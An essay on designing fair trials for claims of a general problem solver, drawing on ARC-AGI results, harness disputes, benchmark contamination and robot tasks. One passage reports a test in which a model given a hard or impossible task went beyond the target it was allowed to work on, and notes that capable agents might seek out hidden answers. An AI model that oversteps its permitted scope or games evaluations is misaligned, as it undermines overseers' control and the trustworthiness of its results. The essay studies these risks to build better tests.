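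Tests that need a fast checker also miss many worthwhile problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. Secret data can help with some of these problems, but only if the generator can obtain the right answer and keep it hidden from the solver.

Smith also judges solvers by their long-run scores. He proves that one program eventually does about as well on every such test as any polynomial-time competitor. Like universal search, this program tries all possible competitors, and the time it needs to find a good one grows exponentially with the competitor's length. A program that is useless in practice could therefore be judged perfect unless the tester sets a deadline.

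The scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose easy problems that take a second to solve alternate with hard ones that take an hour, each problem is worth one point, and skipping one takes a second. A solver that skips every hard problem earns 1,800 points an hour, while one that solves everything earns about two. Smith allows the checker to adjust its scores, but the tester needs to know each problem's difficulty to set fair scores.

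Smith proves that no single test of his kind can be universal. A solver that does as well as possible on test $A$ can be modified to answer badly whenever a problem consists entirely of ones. If such problems are rare in $A$, the solver keeps its score there but gets zero on a test $B$ that contains nothing else. If they are common in $A$, the tester can choose another recognisable form that is rare in $A$. A developer wouldn't sabotage a solver on purpose, but tuning it to one known test can have a similar effect. Smith's remedy is a permanent contest to which anyone can contribute tests.

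### Measuring difficulty and generality

A complex problem can be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of an elaborate environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, instead defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable method and confirm that it works. In simplified form,

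$$\text{difficulty} \approx \min_{\pi \text{ acceptable}} \left[\ell(\pi) + \log_2 t(\pi) + \log_2 m(\pi)\right],$$

where $\ell(\pi)$ is the method's length in bits, $t(\pi)$ the number of steps it takes and $m(\pi)$ the number of trials needed to confirm it. A 30-bit method that takes 1,000 steps and needs 32 trials gives a difficulty of about 45, which corresponds to $2^{45}$ steps of search.

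The result depends on what the tester reveals. Suppose the task is always to produce the same 1,000 random letters. Writing them into a program takes about 4,700 bits. But if the tester shows the correct text after each attempt, a short program that repeats the last text it was shown is enough. Difficulty is also more a property of tasks than of single instances, since a solver can memorise the answer to one instance.

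The definition assumes a search from nothing, which nobody can carry out for hard tasks. Recent work therefore estimates difficulty in other ways. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR measured a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, then calculated the task length at which an AI model has a 50% chance of success. The same year, Lexin Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate more than 16,000 questions from 20 existing tests on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge each requires. They used the ratings to predict which new questions a model would answer correctly. Both approaches measure difficulty from a human point of view, but a task that is hard for people, such as multiplying nine-digit numbers, can be trivial for a program.

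With a difficulty scale, a tester can measure generality separately from ability. Suppose two solvers face ten tasks at each of ten levels. One solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, and the other solves half the tasks at every level, so both solve 50. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that is higher for the first solver, because only difficulty limits it, while the second must be missing whole kinds of easy task. The agent with full marks up to 20 bits and none beyond would count as perfectly general by this measure, whether or not it is very capable.

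### Comparing the schemes

Every scheme, even the Legg–Hutter measure, allows some form of cheating. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can come close to the top score by memorising AIXI's first moves. If rewards lose 5% of their value each round, everything after round 100 counts for only 0.6% of the total. But with two possible signals per round, a table covering those 100 rounds would need about $2^{100}$ entries, so cheating is mainly a danger in tests that can be run in practice.

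| Scheme | Coverage | Computable? | Arbitrary choices | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter measure | All environments a computer can simulate | No | The reference machine, which can reverse the ranking | An impossibly large table of moves |
| Random BF programs | Mostly short interactive programs | Yes, as an estimate | Language, time limit, number of rounds | Tune the agent to environments written in BF |
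| C-test | Letter series with one simple explanation | Yes, but hard questions are expensive to prepare | Language, though it matters less | Write a small program for letter series |
| Anytime test | Interactive environments in which actions matter | Yes | Type of environment, way of presenting it | Use a table if the environments are small |
| Smith's contest | Problems with a fast checker | Yes | Who contributes problems, how many points each earns | Skip hard problems, or specialise in known tests |

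Smith's contest is the best starting point for testing a claim about a fast universal algorithm, because it counts time and anyone can confirm the scores. The tester should set a deadline, give more points for harder problems, and include kinds of problem that the algorithm's developers have never seen. The puzzle test ARC-AGI does something similar by keeping some of its puzzles secret.

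## Running the test against specialists and reading the result

Suppose a company claims that its program solves any problem with a fast checker, and takes at most 100 times as long as the best specialist. The claim names a class of problems, a standard of comparison and a limit on the slowdown factor, so a trial can refute it. The trial has six steps:

1. Freeze the candidate. The company hands over everything the program uses, including its trained networks, written instructions, stored notes and tools, and nobody changes any of it until the trial ends.
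2. Have people with no tie to the company devise new families of problems after the freeze.
3. Give each family a checker, and try the checker on wrong answers.
4. Find or write the best specialist for each family, and run it on the same hardware as the candidate.
5. Raise the size of the instances step by step, with many fresh instances at each size.
6. Record every success, failure and timeout together with the computing it used, and list the cost of training separately.

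The closest thing to such a trial in regular use is ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

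### New problems and fair opponents

A family of problems is new only if its solution can't be learned from the old ones. ARC-AGI-3 used program length to check this, counting two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. If each game has a 2,000-character solution, a joint program of 2,000 characters disqualifies the pair, but one of 2,500 doesn't, even though the second game adds only 500 characters. This threshold removes little more than disguised copies, so a tester who wants independent families should set a much stricter one.

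Checkers need testing too. The ARC-AGI-3 team let programs play at random for up to a million moves to make sure levels could not easily be won by luck. They wanted random play to win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed a higher rate on the opening levels, which teach the game. On one opening level, random play wins once in 355 attempts.

The hardest step is finding the specialist, because a new family doesn't have one yet. The tester can pay a good programmer to write one, and should record what that cost. ARC-AGI-3 uses people instead. Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers keep it only if at least two of them finish it. A machine's score on a level is

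$$\left(\frac{\text{moves a good human player needed}}{\text{moves the machine needed}}\right)^2,$$

with a cap for machines that do better than people. A machine that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1%. This compares two beginners. A program written for one game would know the rules from the start, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system learns, and its scores can't be converted into a slowdown factor.

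Human difficulty is also a poor guide to instance size. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, cites a study which found that the ARC puzzles that are hard for people are not the ones that are hard for AI systems. It is safer to define size by the specialist's running time.

### Reading the times

In the next table, a specialist takes 1, 10 and 100 seconds on instances of growing size. Three candidates solve all the instances correctly.

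| Specialist | Candidate A | Slowdown | Candidate B | Slowdown | Candidate C | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 50 s | 50 | 50 s | 50 | 1,005 s | 1,005 |
| 10 s | 500 s | 50 | 5,000 s | 500 | 1,050 s | 105 |
| 100 s | 5,000 s | 50 | 500,000 s | 5,000 | 1,500 s | 15 |

Candidate A has a constant slowdown factor of 50, which is within the company's limit of 100. Candidate B does just as well on the small instances, but its slowdown grows as the instances get larger. On an instance that takes the specialist 1,000 seconds, A would need about 14 hours and B about 19 months.

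A single number summarises the trend. If the specialist's time rises from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and the candidate's from $c_1$ to $c_2$, the growth exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{\log(c_2/c_1)}{\log(s_2/s_1)}.$$

The ratio of logarithms is 1 for A and $\log 10{,}000 / \log 100 = 2$ for B, so B's time grows as the square of the specialist's. B fails the constant-factor claim, but it could still satisfy the polynomial claim, because the square of a polynomial is a polynomial.

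Candidate C spends 1,000 seconds learning about the family and then works at a fifth of the specialist's speed. It exceeds the company's limit on the small and medium instances but is the best of the three on the large ones. If C can keep what it has learned, it needs the 1,000 seconds only once, so the tester should time the learning separately. Hutter's algorithm also has a long start-up time followed by a constant-factor slowdown.

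Time limits can distort these results. If the tester stops every run after 10,000 seconds, B solves none of the large instances, and averaging only over the instances it solved would leave out its worst results. The tester should record the stopped runs as "at least 10,000 seconds", which gives a slowdown of at least 100.

### Why the trial never proves the constant

Imagine a fourth candidate that takes

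$$50t + \frac{t^3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

seconds when the specialist takes $t$. At 100 seconds its slowdown is 50.01, and no stopwatch would tell it from candidate A. At 10,000 seconds the slowdown is 150, and at 100,000 it is 10,050. However far the tester goes, some formula of this kind fits all the measurements and rises steeply afterwards. Real programs behave like this when, for example, their data no longer fit into memory. Only a proof covers the sizes that nobody ran.

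The number of families raises a similar problem. If a candidate passes the test on all 30 families chosen at random from some source, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 10% of the families from that source, since $0.9^{30}$ is about 4%. Lowering the 10% bound to 1% takes about 300 families. Neither result covers families that the source would never produce.

A finite trial can refute a claim. It can also support the practical claim for the kinds of problem tested, up to the largest size tested, which is enough for most buyers.

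### Counting the cost

Suppose the candidate cost \$100 million to train, needs \$1,000 of practice on each new family and costs \$1 per instance. A specialist costs \$50,000 to write and one cent per instance. Ignoring the training cost, the candidate is cheaper for families with fewer than about 49,500 instances, even though each run costs 100 times as much. If 10,000 families share the training cost, it adds \$10,000 to each, and the break-even point falls to about 39,400 instances. Nobody knows beforehand how many families will share the training cost, so it belongs in its own column.

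ARC Prize's published 2025 results on ARC-AGI-2 allow a comparison between a specialist and a general model. The competition winner, a small model trained on artificial puzzles of the same kind, solved 24% of the puzzles at \$0.20 each. Anthropic's general model Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at \$2.20, and a system that repeatedly refined a Google model's answers solved 54% at \$30. The specialist therefore solved 1.2 puzzles per dollar, the general model 0.17 and the refinement system 0.018. The hidden puzzles were not exactly the same in all three cases, but that can't explain a sevenfold difference between the specialist and the general model.

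The specialist still solved the fewest puzzles. As in Smith's contest, a score based only on successes per dollar would favour solvers that skip hard instances, so the tester should report the success rate at several budgets.

### Passing without a general method

A candidate may simply contain a large library of specialists. The main control is to test it on problem families invented after the freeze, since no library can hold a method for a problem that did not exist. Sometimes the library is easy to see. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected a general model to a humanoid robot and had it tidy a kitchen it had never seen. The model chose what to do and in what order, but it called on ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. To learn how much the general model contributes, a tester would give it a task for which no skill exists.

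A candidate may use a library of specialised modules, since a portfolio of solvers also counts as one fixed procedure. In the discussion under the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's essay *General intelligence test*, a commenter expects that almost any AI people build will have separate modules for tasks such as vision. The reply is that we can be sure of general intelligence only if the system developed its skills without such additions, but that standard is too strict for this purpose. The test should check whether the candidate can add the next module without its developers' help, and how long it takes.

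Leaked answers are harder to detect. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning contained the phrase "Target is Green (3)". The puzzle data consist of numbers, and the prompt did not specify which colour each number stands for or that the puzzles came from ARC-AGI. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, though not necessarily the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. Repeating this produces millions of examples, which cover the area so densely that the hidden puzzles contain little that is new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both of its older tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

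ARC Prize therefore keeps its test puzzles secret, has companies agree not to store them, and compares scores on public and hidden puzzles. The comparison works only if the tester knows which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly harder, but the foundation's later testing policy describes the public games as harder. If the relative difficulty is that uncertain, a gap between the two scores reveals little about whether puzzles leaked. Testing the same people on both sets would show which is harder.

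A capable agent might also try to find the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A tester shouldn't rely on such figures when it is easy to disconnect the candidate from the internet and keep the answers on another machine.

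Developers can also tune the setup to the test. A language model works inside a harness, the software that passes it each problem, carries out its decisions and manages what it remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games as examples, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Testing a harness on unfamiliar problems shows whether the ability belongs to the system or to the people who wrote the harness.

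People can supply the same kind of help in a prompt. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, cites a 2024 study that compared a language model working alone with physicians using the same model. The model did better alone, but the researchers had spent considerable time perfecting its prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. In the trial described here, the company freezes the prompt too.

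Some changes to the setup are general, however. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded its model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. With those changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

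Both sides have a point, and ARC Prize now reports two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Those features contain nothing about the games, so it seems right to count them as part of the candidate, but then every candidate must get the same treatment. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, and TNW's own coverage, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

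A system could still pass by brute force. The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-3 penalises blind trial and error by counting moves, but it doesn't count computation between moves. A system that could simulate the game internally might therefore try a billion plans and still get full marks. Achille and Soatto's "savant", which succeeds by computing power alone, would pass. A fixed computing budget would limit this. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at \$10,000, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about \$17,000 and \$50,000. The run that scored 99.9% cost about \$340 for each of the 55 hidden games. People received about \$13 for each game they tried, plus \$5 if they finished it.

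### Looking for stupidity

A high average can hide a complete failure. A candidate that solves 95% of the instances in nine families and none in the tenth averages 85.5%. Armstrong's essay suggests that testers look for such failures, since he defines a general intelligence as one that does not behave stupidly in a novel environment. They should not announce the test in advance, and they may even change the rules halfway through. He argues that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, proves little about a machine built to pass it. A tester who might pick any real problem is much harder to prepare for.

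Commenters objected that "stupidly" has no clear meaning and that people would fail too. One imagined a world in which whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again. Another mentioned people who can't find a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong conceded that the idea was not yet well defined and that generality is a matter of degree.

We can define a candidate as stupid in a domain if a specialist that uses little compute solves nearly all the instances there, while the candidate fails on most of them or exceeds its claimed slowdown factor. Failing in a world without any usable pattern doesn't make a candidate stupid, since specialists fail there too. Unaided people still count as stupid under this definition in some domains, such as long multiplication.

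Changing the form of a task is a good way to find such domains. A commenter on Armstrong's essay remarks that describing an action as well as a person can is different from performing it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested that difference on five Claude models in six everyday situations. When the models wrote what they would do in a situation, they nearly always behaved well. When they steered a simulated robot through the same situation, they often misunderstood what was around them. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not everyday rates, but no written test would have revealed the problem.

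### What a solution reveals about the method

Roitblat objects to all tests of this kind because, he argues, a correct answer never shows how the system found it. A general method would pass the test, but so might a method that works only on that test, so inferring a general method from a pass commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For ARC-AGI, he imagines people labelling every possible grid pattern with its rule, so that the machine only has to look up their labels. Labelling every pattern is impossible, since a 30 × 30 grid with ten colours can be filled in $10^{900}$ ways, but training on millions of invented puzzles is a similar approach.

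As logic the objection is correct. As a reason to ignore test results it is weak, because evidence can favour one explanation without excluding the other. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a candidate uses a general method. If a general method would pass with a probability of 80% and a test-specific one with a probability of 2%, a pass raises the 20% to about 91%:

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.02} \approx 0.91.$$

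On a public test whose answers are in everyone's training data, both kinds of method would pass equally often, and the estimate would stay at 20%. So Roitblat is right about many popular benchmarks. The controls are meant to keep the false-pass rate low, in this case 2%.

Running times can also help a tester infer which method a program used. In one of Roitblat's examples, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares because each domino covers one black and one red square and the missing corners have the same colour. A program could reach this answer by counting colours or by trying every arrangement. Enlarging the board would distinguish the two methods. Dominoes can cover a full 8 × 8 board in about 13 million ways and a 10 × 10 board in about 259 billion, so exhaustive search would become roughly 20,000 times slower, while counting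 colours would take hardly any longer.

Sometimes the tester can directly observe how a system solves problems. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 games with access to a programming environment, it wrote a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks more like a general system building specialists than one looking up stored answers. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, welcomes this model-building but calls its robustness the key open question, and expects the system to do best where answers can be checked.

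The proof that VP ≠ VNP and the other results of autumn 2026 have refuted Roitblat's claim, also made in 2025, that such models could not solve insight problems that nobody had yet solved.

### How present systems do on games

In May 2025 the best models solved 3% of ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treated scores below 5% as noise. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Opus 4.6, although people could solve every game. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with its adapter, and it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on move count for longer.

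The table gives some of the scores that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for models from September to November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |
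| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the grid puzzles but differ by 70 points on the games. If ability on the puzzles were general, it should have carried over to the games. But part of the gap may come from the harnesses used, since the list doesn't show which one produced each score. The choice can matter a lot, as when GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

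The harness even changes which model scores higher. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from an adapted setup, and it scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable 5.2 is ahead on the standard setup, with 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This dependence on the tester's choices resembles Leike and Hutter's result about reference machines, though here both systems do well.

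ARC Prize says it does not regard GPT-6 Astra as a human-level general intelligence. Unlike most real tasks, the games have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite end.

### Robots, judgement and the weather

Household work lacks all three. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, using a procedure close to the one recommended here (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Fable 5.2 in 43.

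Results varied sharply between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. These two chores, which most adults would have no trouble doing, are the domains of stupidity that Armstrong wanted testers to find.

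On average, purpose-built robot models no longer do better than the best general language models. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a firm that evaluates robot software, combines many benchmarks into one rating and puts two general language models ahead of every dedicated robot model. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a direct comparison on a two-armed robot, in which GPT-6 Astra picked out the right object 90% of the time and conventional control software 30%. With a success rate that low, the conventional software is a weak opponent, and a fair trial would use the best specialist available.

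The general models are also slow. Playground found that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about \$115. Playground also suspects that the recent gains are not entirely general. Until October, a model's skill at programming predicted its skill with robots fairly well. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 rating points above that prediction, so its odds of beating a given rival are about nine times what was expected. Playground thinks that the companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but it can't confirm this from public results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is similarly strong at programming but shows no such excess.

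Judging research is another weak point. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against 50% for coin tossing and an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, luck alone can move a score by five points or more, so the ranking means little. But the same generation of models had scored close to 100% on difficult mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test. Mowshowitz makes the same contrast, crediting GPT-6.2 Astra with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom".

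People still choose specialist systems for some jobs. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center counts a hurricane-forecasting model built by Google DeepMind among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, up to early September, the model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. The center's use of this model doesn't show that a general system couldn't forecast hurricanes, because a good, cheap specialist would be worth keeping even if one could.

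### What the uneven record shows

The record refutes the claim that some current system can do everything people can, since failure in a single domain, such as laundry, is enough. It doesn't refute the claim that a universal algorithm exists, because a better system might succeed where current ones fail. The successes don't establish generality either. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, calls it a fallacy of composition to infer from some astonishing results that a system is astonishing in general, and the dishwasher example supports him.

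A universal algorithm with a small constant slowdown factor would trail every specialist by about the same amount. A solver that relies on learned knowledge should be uneven, because by Achille and Soatto's formula, its speed-up on a problem depends on how much information the solution shares with the training data. Mathematics, programming and grid games have plentiful examples and perfect checkers, while tasks involving wet dishes or research proposals lack both. The results fit a solver that relies on learned knowledge much better, although the formula doesn't show how much of each gap comes from missing data and how much from slow vision or clumsy control.

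How the gaps close is more informative than where they are. ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 99.9% in six months, so a domain where every system fails in March may be easy by September. If developers close each gap by gathering examples and training for that domain, they are adding to a library, and testers should count that work as part of what each new family requires. If a frozen system closes the next gap by itself, after a little practice, the case for a general method becomes much stronger. A tester who repeated the trial every few months, always with new families, could record how much work each one took to master. If that amount kept falling from one unrelated family to the next, it would be the best evidence for a universal problem solver that trials can provide.
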